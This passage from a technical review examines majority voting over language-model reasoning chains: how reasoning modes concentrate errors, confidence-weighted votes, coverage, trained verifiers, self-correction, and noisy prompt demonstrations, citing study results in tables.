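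The decline is also not a clean test of majority voting, because Loo had a second model read all the chains and pick the answer it judged most consistent, rather than counting votes. Another model then graded the result. This resembles universal self-consistency, which also lost accuracy when the prompt contained more responses. Loo attributes the decline to occasional errors in the additional chains that the second model fails to suppress. In a vote count, a few errors cannot outvote a large majority of correct answers. Althoubi measured how often a vote over eight samples gave the wrong answer to a question that the model mostly got right, and the rate was at most 0.2% in every test.

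### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing R1 with GPT-4o cannot isolate the effect of long reasoning, because the two models also differ in size, training data and much else. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, depending on a setting in the prompt template. Althoubi tested the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, drawing eight samples per question in each mode at a temperature of 0.6. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME, AMC (an easier mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions with ten options each. Bahuguna had tried a similar switch on a hosted model, but the provider ignored the setting.

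Even with reasoning off, the 8B model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem on MATH-500, versus 5,251 with reasoning on. So the comparison is probably between an ordinary written solution and a long chain of thought, rather than between no reasoning and some.

The study's AIME results support DeepSeek's claim about long chains. Turning reasoning on raised the 32B model's single-sample accuracy from 22.5% to 76.3%. Eight samples with reasoning off used more tokens than one with it on (about 25,000 against 14,500), yet voting over eight samples added only 4.7 points on average across the study's four non-reasoning models or modes.

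The main question was whether the remaining wrong samples give different answers or the same one. If three of eight samples are right, the correct answer wins the vote when the five wrong ones all differ, ties when exactly three of them agree, and loses when all five agree.

Althoubi measures this with the chance that two wrong samples for the same question, drawn at random, give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, this is

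$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If three of five wrong samples give one answer and the other two give another, $C$ is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.4. It is 0 when all the wrong answers differ and 1 when they are all the same. The study averages $C$ over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

The second measure is the share of questions on which at most three of a model's eight samples are correct. These are the questions where the spread of the wrong answers can matter, although voting can't help on those with no correct sample. Each cell gives the value with reasoning off, then on.

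| Test | $C$, 8B | $C$, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

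In all ten comparisons, $C$ rose and the share of mostly wrong questions fell, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The models made far fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were more often shared across chains. One likely reason is that checking within a chain catches accidental slips, which differ from chain to chain, but misses misunderstandings that every chain repeats.

The rise in $C$ could have come from a difference in the questions. The 8B model had at least two wrong samples on only 25 MATH-500 problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 when it was off, and those 25 are presumably the hardest. When Althoubi kept only questions on which both modes had at least two errors, $C$ still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. The tenth comparison, AMC with the 32B model, shows the largest rise in the table, but it had only seven such questions, so the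 evidence for that rise is weak.

The individual comparisons are weaker evidence than the pattern across them. Only six of the ten confidence intervals for the rise in $C$ exclude zero, and only four of the nine on matched questions do. $C$ rose in all ten comparisons, which would have a probability of about one in a thousand if the mode made no difference. But that figure assumes ten independent tests, and these come from just two models. Results from four more models show the same pattern. On MATH-500, all four reasoning models or modes had a $C$ above 0.45, a threshold Althoubi had fixed in advance, and all four non-reasoning ones were below it. On the two multiple-choice sets, the reasoning model or mode had the higher $C$ in 14 of 16 pairings.

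Althoubi also counted distinct answers, and on MATH-500 the 8B model gave 339 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This count is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer different wrong answers. The multiple-choice results do not have this problem, because the options are the same in both modes, but a preference for certain letters could explain some of the agreement. Althoubi replies that the two modes share the same parameters and prompt, so such a preference cannot explain the difference between them. That holds only if the preference is equally strong in both modes, which a test with shuffled options could check.

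More shared errors should make agreement a worse guide to correctness, and overall it was slightly worse with reasoning on. On the four tests other than MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement for the 8B model was 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with it on. Most of the difference came from particular tests, such as MMLU-Pro, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.723. On GPQA the two modes were almost equal.

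Bahuguna did not explain why agreement failed to identify the questions where voting does harm. Althoubi suggests that it failed because reasoning concentrates errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models were not reasoning models.

The study is a single-author preprint that tests open models with at most 32 billion parameters and draws only eight samples per question. Althoubi wrote down sixteen predictions before seeing the relevant numbers, and eleven of them held.

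### What share of the remaining errors does a vote remove?

The raw gain from voting makes reasoning models look like poor candidates for it. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples added 1.1 points on average to the four reasoning models or modes and 3.5 points to the four others. But a model that already scores 96% can't gain more than 4 points. Dividing the gain by the errors available to remove gives a fairer comparison:

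$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_8 - \text{accuracy}_1}{1 - \text{accuracy}_1}$$

Here are six of the eight results on MATH-500:

| Model | One sample | Vote over 8 | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |
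| Gemma-3-27B (not a reasoning model) | 90.2% | 92.0% | 1.8 | 18% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B (a reasoning model) | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.6 | 17% |

In both Qwen3 models, turning reasoning on cut the gain from voting to about a third or less, but hardly changed the share of errors that voting removed. That share averaged 25.0% across four models or modes with reasoning and 24.9% across four without. The averages are this close partly by luck, since the individual shares range from 17% to 32% and Olmo's gain of 0.6 points amounts to three questions. An earlier version of Althoubi's paper presented the threefold difference in raw gain as a finding, which Althoubi later withdrew.

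On the other four tests combined, voting removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the non-reasoning models' errors. The reasoning models gained more on AIME (9.2 points against 4.7) and GPQA (5.3 against 3.5), while the non-reasoning models gained more on AMC and MMLU-Pro.

If reasoning makes errors more alike, these results are surprisingly good. Althoubi attributes them to two effects that roughly cancel: shared errors make it harder for the correct answer to win a vote, but fewer questions depend on such votes. However, dividing by the remaining errors already accounts for most of the second effect. For the 8B model on MATH-500, reasoning made errors 3 times rarer and questions the model answered wrongly most of the time 3.4 times rarer. The equal shares may therefore simply mean that the concentration of errors did little to weaken voting on this test.

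Althoubi also ran a more direct check, using only questions where one to three of the eight samples were right. The vote still found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant, partly because accurate models leave few such questions to study. Althoubi therefore doesn't claim to have shown that concentrated errors make voting less effective.

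### Does it help to weight votes by confidence?

If wrong answers increasingly agree, counting alone will not expose them, though some measure of each chain's quality might. But after correction for the number of tests, none of Althoubi's 280 weighted votes significantly beat an unweighted vote. Before correction, only five passed the 5% significance threshold, fewer than the 14 that chance could produce. Two papers from 2025 nevertheless report gains.

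One is by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. In their best version, the model reads its own finished answer and says whether it is correct, and the confidence score $c_i$ is the probability it gives to "correct". This takes about 20 extra tokens of input and one of output. The weight of a vote is then

$$\tilde{c}_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(c_j/T)}$$

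A very large $T$ makes all the weights equal, which gives the plain vote, while a $T$ close to zero selects the answer of the most confident chain. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose $T$ for each model on a tenth of the questions.

The tests covered nine models from 2 to 123 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on four sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. On average, a weighted vote over ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6, so it needed 46% fewer samples. When both methods used ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by a relative 1.1%, which would turn 70% into about 70.8%. A plain vote can need many more samples to match that small gain because its accuracy is rising slowly by the tenth sample.

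They also show why a well-calibrated score can be useless as a weight. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and reports exactly those figures as its confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but every chain for a given question gets the same weight. A useful weight must separate right from wrong answers to the same question. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, their best score ranked the right answer higher 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score with the best calibration, a plain yes or no from the model, did so 52.2% of the time and saved the fewest samples.

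Fu and colleagues worked with reasoning models and took confidence from the token probabilities. Their score for position $i$ in a chain is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most probable tokens. It is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very large negative logarithms. With two tokens at 98% and 1%, the score is 2.3, and with 50% and 40% it is 0.8. The confidence of a whole chain can be the average over all its tokens, or over only the last 2,048, where they suspected that reasoning often goes wrong.

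They then used the score in two ways. Weighting counts each chain's vote in proportion to its confidence. Filtering discards the 90% of chains with the lowest confidence, then holds a weighted vote among the rest, about 51 of the original 512. The table gives accuracy in percent. Weighting uses the average score, and filtering uses the score for the last 2,048 tokens.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Filtered vote |
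|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

In the results Fu and colleagues report, weighting by average confidence never changed the plain vote's accuracy by more than 0.4 points, which agrees with Althoubi. Most of the improvement came from filtering, which Althoubi did not test and could hardly have tested with eight samples, since a tenth of eight is less than one chain. Filtering sometimes lowered accuracy, including by 4 points for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's overconfidence on questions it gets wrong, and suggest that discarding only the bottom 10% is safer.

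Each competition has only about 30 questions, so DeepSeek-8B's 14-point gain from filtering on HMMT comes from roughly four of them. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repetitions, but each repetition drew from the same stored chains for the same questions, so the averages are weak evidence of how filtering would do on new questions.

Statistical power probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Taubenfeld and colleagues had about 17,000 questions and averaged over nine models, so they could detect an effect of less than a point. Althoubi tested each combination separately on 83 to 500 questions, where an effect that small would be hard to tell from chance. The average improvement on the largest set was 0.15 points. The two results are compatible if weighting improves accuracy by a fraction of a point.

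The type of model may matter too. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the probability of the answer token. When the other five signals were equal, a higher probability made the 8B version of Qwen3 more likely to be right with reasoning off, but less likely with reasoning on. A weight that helps in one mode could therefore hurt in the other. The sharpness of the weights also matters. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used their scores directly, without the tuned $T$, the saving fell from 46% to 32%.

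For reasoning models, the better-supported benefit of confidence scores is that they save tokens. Fu and colleagues used theirs to abandon a chain as soon as its confidence dropped too low, and to stop sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agreed. With DeepSeek-8B on the 30 AIME 2025 questions, a plain vote over 512 samples used 401 million tokens and scored 82.3%. The version that kept only the most confident tenth used 124 million and scored 86.4%.

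Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, weight votes without using token probabilities. The model regenerates part of a chain, and an answer gets more weight the more often it reappears, because correct chains turned out to be more reproducible. Across five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, the weighted vote typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which the plain vote levels off, and 21 times fewer in the best case.

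## What can correct a wrong majority?

When a majority vote returns a wrong answer, a better way of choosing among the samples could correct it only if at least one sample reached the correct answer. Otherwise, the correct answer has to come from somewhere else. Weighting votes by confidence is one way of choosing among the samples, but it rarely changes the winner.

### Why coverage rises after the vote levels off

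Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. If a model answers question $q$ correctly with probability $p_q$, its expected coverage over $Q$ questions with $m$ samples each is

$$\text{coverage}(m) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left[1-(1-p_q)^m\right]$$

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 1% of the time and the most common wrong answer 30% of the time. The chance that at least one sample is correct is 63% with 100 samples and more than 99% with 500. But the vote will almost never return the correct answer in either case.

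Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is now an old model. On 128 problems from MATH, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried to select the correct answers using a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

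High coverage doesn't always mean a model can solve the problems. Someone who guesses whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random has a 1.6% chance of hitting an AIME answer in 16 tries, but a chance above 99.99% in 10,000. The coverage of Pythia-160M, a very small model, on MATH rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and many of those hits were probably luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's chains that had reached the listed answer on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them sound, but they didn't repeat this check on MATH.

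### Overriding the vote on 150 competition questions

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured coverage with a more practical number of samples. They drew 16 samples per question from three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B), using 30 questions from each of five recent mathematics contests. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer was among the samples in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect method of choosing among the samples would have left about 57% of the errors uncorrected.

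They then collected eight more answers per question and replaced the original vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. The new answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from running Python programs it wrote, or from another of the three models.

Replacing a vote can also do harm. If $R$ replacements in $N$ cases turn a wrong answer into the right one, and $D$ turn the right answer into a wrong one, accuracy changes by

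$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N} = \frac{O}{N}\left(\frac{R}{O}-\frac{D}{O}\right)$$

where $O$ is the total number of replacements. Some of them exchange one wrong answer for another and don't affect accuracy. With 10 replacements in 200 cases, of which 6 are corrections and 2 are new errors, accuracy rises by 2 points.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each required level of agreement. The rows for other models are averages over three pairs.

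| Source of the eight new answers | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs by the same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model changed little because the new samples came from the same answer distribution as the old ones. In 60% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, no answer appeared in five or more of the eight new samples. In another 31%, at least five of the new samples repeated the wrong answer.

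Programs did better. Per 100 cases, they made 2.8 corrections and 0.7 new errors when five had to agree, and 2.6 corrections and no new errors when six had to agree. These results come from few questions, however, since unanimous programs changed the vote on only eight distinct ones.

A program can search through thousands of cases that a model could not write out reliably in a chain of thought. Ma and Zhang compared running programs written by GPT-OSS-20B with asking the model to predict what they would print. Running the programs changed 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while using the predictions changed no votes. This suggests that running the programs provided information the model could not supply itself. But the 15 votes came from five questions, and Ma and Zhang explored this agreement threshold after seeing test results.

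Running a program can't correct a misreading of the question, because the program will solve the wrong problem. Many programs also failed to produce a usable answer. In 67% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least one of the eight programs failed this way, so the eight could not be unanimous.

### Adding a second model

A more accurate second model produced the largest gains in the table, but anyone who has that model could also use it alone. These are the accuracies in percent when five of the second model's eight answers had to agree:

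| First model + second model | First alone, 16 samples | Second alone, 8 samples | Second alone, 16 samples | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B + GPT-OSS-20B | 69.6 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B + Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B + Qwen3-30B | 81.3 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 86.0 |

Adding Qwen3-30B raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy by 14 points, but Qwen3-30B alone did slightly better with the same eight samples. Only the last pair scored higher than its stronger member. It used 24 samples and beat 16 samples from Qwen3-30B by 1.8 points, a lead that could be chance (confidence interval −0.7 to 4.4). Requiring more agreement made the combinations with DeepSeek-8B worse because it kept more of that model's wrong votes.

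The second model adds information because its training and errors differ from the first model's. The first model's vote added little to the second's. Two equally accurate models with different errors might do better, but these results don't include such a pair.

### Choosing with a trained verifier

If the correct answer is among the samples, a verifier can select it by scoring each solution instead of counting answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to write solutions and sampled 100 for each training problem. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a separate model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. On a new problem, their system samples 100 solutions and returns the one with the highest estimate, a procedure called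 best-of-n selection.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The labels give the verifier information that a vote lacks, because they come from the known answers to thousands of other problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) later used a separately trained verifier to raise a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 68.2% to above 80%.

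A verifier's own errors limit what it can do, especially when correct solutions are rare. Suppose it accepts a share $s$ of the correct solutions and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If a sample is correct with probability $p$, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Even a verifier that accepts 95% of correct solutions and only 5% of wrong ones will accept mostly wrong solutions when correct samples are rare. If 30% of the samples are correct, 89% of the solutions it accepts will be right, but if only 1% are correct, just 16% will be. Drawing more samples doesn't improve that share, which helps explain why accuracy on MATH did not rise with coverage when the reward model chose the answers.

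Best-of-n selection can get less accurate with more samples. In Cobbe and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose up to 400 samples and then fell, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. The more solutions the system scores, the more likely it is to find one of these. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by letting the top-ranked solutions vote (the best three to five out of 100, or about 30 out of 3,200), which reduces the effect of any one inflated score.

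A verifier's score can also be used to weight each sample's vote. If 40% of samples reach the correct answer and 45% reach a wrong one, average scores of 0.6 and 0.5 are enough to reverse the result (0.24 against 0.225). If only 10% were correct and 45% still reached the wrong answer, the correct samples' average score would have to be more than 4.5 times that of the wrong ones. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that the accuracy of a weighted vote also levels off as samples are added, but at a higher level than that of a plain vote if the reward model is better than random. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a weighted vote falls short of the best possible result however many samples it uses, even with an accurate reward model.

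Software tests are verifiers too, and they can reject correct work. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems where at least one attempt passed the tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution for 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues checked.

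Newer models are still poor verifiers in some settings. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged individual reasoning steps and caught 21% of the unsound ones. A round of self-correction raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7% by cutting false alarms from 144 to 76 per 1,000 steps, but it still caught only 20% of the unsound steps. The reported rates imply that about 84 in 1,000 steps were unsound, so approving every step would have been about 92% accurate.

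Ma and Zhang had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, choose among DeepSeek-8B's five leading answers. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions but fell by 1.1 points on another.

Mathematical proofs have no final answer to count, so systems now rely on verifiers that read the whole argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to find problems in a proof, then uses a further check to filter out problems the verifier invented. It also trains the model that writes the proofs to find and fix problems before it finishes. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) instead prompts a model to check every step and report errors and gaps without fixing them. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), this method reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with publicly available models. A medal for a whole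 system doesn't show how much of its success came from checking rather than from extra attempts.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to review its answer and correct any mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this without giving the models any outside information. Each model answered, criticised its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent before the first review and after the second:

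| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

Reviews did correct some errors. In one problem, Christina invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the missing guests twice and answered $18, but corrected this to $24 on review. On GSM8K as a whole, however, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Asking a model to look for problems may itself lead it to change a right answer.

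Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This kept the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, so GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. With nine responses, the debate scored 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote.

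Detecting an error and correcting it seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Because the Claude model corrected more errors than it detected, some of its corrections were probably second attempts that happened to succeed.

Reasoning models reflect on their work within the chain of thought, but most of these reflections don't change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

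The study does not count corrections made before the first answer, which may be where long chains help most. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that open models could often repair errors inserted into their chains. But *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) found that small models spontaneously changed approach in only about 6% of chains, and that these chains were generally less accurate. Prompting the models to reconsider when they were uncertain raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points.

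A separate review works better on newer models when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Review removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. It adds no outside information, but it can test an answer against the formula, which a vote never does.

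The gains were smaller on harder questions without such a check. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%.

Even closely related recent models can differ in how much they benefit from review. *SIRIS* (2026) asked models to judge whether errors in a simulator invalidated a recommendation, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and introduced 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. So the 2023 finding that review usually lowers accuracy no longer holds generally, though new errors can still cancel most of the benefit. Stav and colleagues compared review only with the model's first answer, so their gains don't show that review would beat a vote using the same amount of computation.

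## Does voting help when the prompt or the reasoning so far contains mistakes?

In most of the experiments so far, the prompts were correct and only the model made mistakes. People who write demonstrations also make mistakes, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues tested whether voting makes up for them. They took the usual demonstrations for GSM8K and replaced every number in the reasoning, except the final answer, with a random one. In one demonstration, 3 cars are in a parking lot and 2 more arrive. The altered reasoning starts with 7 cars, adds 6 and ends with 7 + 6 = 5.

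| LaMDA on GSM8K | Correct reasoning | Random numbers | Gap in points | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | 17.1% | 14.9% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Vote over 40 chains | 27.7% | 23.4% | 4.3 | 84% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that self-consistency can "fill in the gaps" left by imperfect prompts. Voting raised accuracy with both the correct and the flawed prompt. A vote over 40 chains with the flawed prompt scored 23.4%, compared with 17.1% for a single chain with the correct prompt. But voting with the correct prompt scored 27.7%, so the flaw lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, about twice the drop with a single chain. As a share of accuracy with the correct prompt, the drop was about the same with or without voting.

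The random numbers did surprisingly little harm. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh with a similar result. The study found that it hardly matters whether the numbers and equations in the demonstrations are correct, but that naming the wrong things, or leaving out either the equations or the explanatory text, drastically lowers accuracy.

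A vote can widen the gap because a flaw in the prompt, like a hint, affects every sample. Suppose that on one question the flaw lowers the correct answer's probability from 70% to 55% and raises its only serious rival from 20% to 35%. A single sample loses 15 points of accuracy, but a large vote loses almost nothing because the correct answer still leads. On another question, the correct answer falls from 45% to 35% while the rival rises from 35% to 45%. A single sample loses only 10 points, but by the convergence rule a large vote goes from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. Whether voting widens or narrows the gap on a whole test depends on how many questions of each kind it contains.

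### False steps in demonstrations with correct answers

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* Their dataset, NoRa, has 26,391 questions of three kinds: adding in base 9 or base 11, translating commands such as "turn around right" into sequences of actions, and working out family relations. Each prompt has three demonstrations whose questions and answers are correct, but whose reasoning has extra steps inserted.

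Some of the inserted steps are true but irrelevant. For example, one demonstration lists the Earth's five oceans in the middle of a base-9 sum. Others are inaccurate. To add 86 and 57 in base 9, one demonstration correctly adds the last digits in base 10, 6 + 7 = 13. It then inserts "13 + 8 = 21", which is true in base 10 but false in base 9 and isn't needed for the sum, before converting 13 to the digit 4 with 1 to carry. The remaining steps don't use the inserted one, and they reach the right answer, 154. A clean base-9 demonstration has eight steps, and the three levels of noise add two, four or six more.

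Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 300 questions per task at a temperature of 1, running each question five times. Each vote therefore probably used far fewer chains than the 40 in the 2022 test. The table gives percent accuracy, first for one sample and then for the vote. The figures for flawed demonstrations are averages over the three noise levels.

| Task | Clean steps | Irrelevant steps added | Inaccurate steps added |
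|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4 → 61.5 | 32.1 → 42.1 | 13.1 → 18.5 |
| Base-11 addition | 23.9 → 33.7 | 14.5 → 18.9 | 8.1 → 10.8 |
| Commands, same length as the demonstrations | 32.7 → 35.3 | 25.4 → 28.8 | 26.0 → 30.0 |
| Commands, longer than the demonstrations | 9.2 → 13.0 | 6.5 → 7.7 | 6.6 → 8.2 |
| Family relations | 45.7 → 52.0 | 42.7 → 45.3 | 32.8 → 42.5 |

Voting raised every average in the table, but it did little to offset the inaccurate steps in arithmetic. On base-9 addition, these steps lowered accuracy by 33.3 points with a single sample and 43.0 points with voting. Voting kept a marginally larger share of the accuracy with clean demonstrations, 30% compared with 28%. Across all ten comparisons, voting widened the accuracy gap between clean and flawed demonstrations in seven and lowered the share of accuracy kept in six. It narrowed the gap for the shorter commands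 and for family relations with inaccurate steps.

Voting made little difference at the highest level of noise. With six inaccurate steps in each demonstration, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 7.5% on base 9 and fell from 3.6% to 3.3% on base 11. With no demonstrations, GPT-3.5 scored 7.2% on base-9 addition, higher than the 6.0% it scored from a single sample with these noisy ones. Accuracy fell from 11.3% with one noisy demonstration to 5.7% with five, whereas with clean demonstrations it rose from 24.8% to 50.5%.

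The inaccurate steps lowered accuracy far more here than random numbers did on GSM8K. The models and tasks differ, but one likely reason is that GPT-3.5 can rarely add in base 9 without help, so it has to learn the procedure from the demonstrations. Consistent with this, accuracy fell only to 34.5% when Zhou and colleagues swapped the reasoning between demonstrations, so that each question came with the steps for a different one. The swapped steps still show a correct way to add in base 9.

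### How much of the gain was due to temperature?

The single samples in the table are a weak baseline because sampling at a temperature of 1 introduces many accidental errors. At a temperature of zero, one answer per question scored 61.0% on clean base-9 prompts, almost as high as the 61.5% from voting at a temperature of 1. On clean base-11 prompts, it scored 34.0%, slightly higher than voting. Lowering the temperature could therefore have produced nearly all of the apparent gain from voting on clean arithmetic, without extra computation.

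How robust voting looks also depends on the baseline. With two inaccurate steps per demonstration, base-9 accuracy at a temperature of zero was 29.7%, down 31.3 points from the clean prompt. Voting accuracy fell 28.8 points, to 32.7%. The accuracy of a single sample at a temperature of 1 fell only 23.2 points, but from a much lower clean score. Measured by these drops, voting looks less robust than a single sample at a temperature of 1 and slightly more robust than one at a temperature of zero. With irrelevant steps at the highest noise level in base 11, however, a temperature of zero scored higher than voting, at 17.0% compared with 15.0%.

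Voting beat a temperature of zero on the longer commands with clean prompts, scoring 13.0% against 6.3%. Zhou and colleagues found that very low temperatures made the model repeat itself, and up to 30% of its responses on the command tasks ran past the length limit.

They conclude that self-consistency can improve robustness "without true denoising". Voting removes some of the random errors the model makes when it follows a flawed prompt, but the false steps remain in the prompt and affect every sample. Asking the model to correct its own responses lowered accuracy on every task when the demonstrations were clean, from 46.4% to 24.3% on base-9 addition. With flawed demonstrations, it lowered the average in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was base-9 addition with inaccurate steps, where accuracy rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. Asking the model to rephrase the prompt helped at the highest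 level of inaccurate noise in base 9, where accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 7.5% for voting, but it cut accuracy on clean base-9 prompts to 26.2%.

### What one clean demonstration can repair

Their own remedy needs one demonstration that the user knows to be clean. The method, called contrastive denoising, has four steps:

1. Show the model the clean demonstration next to a flawed one and ask it to rewrite the flawed explanation, making five attempts for each flawed demonstration.
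2. Discard any attempt that no longer reaches that demonstration's known answer, and pick two of the rest at random.
3. Build two prompts from the rewritten demonstrations, add the clean one to each, and sample five answers in total.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

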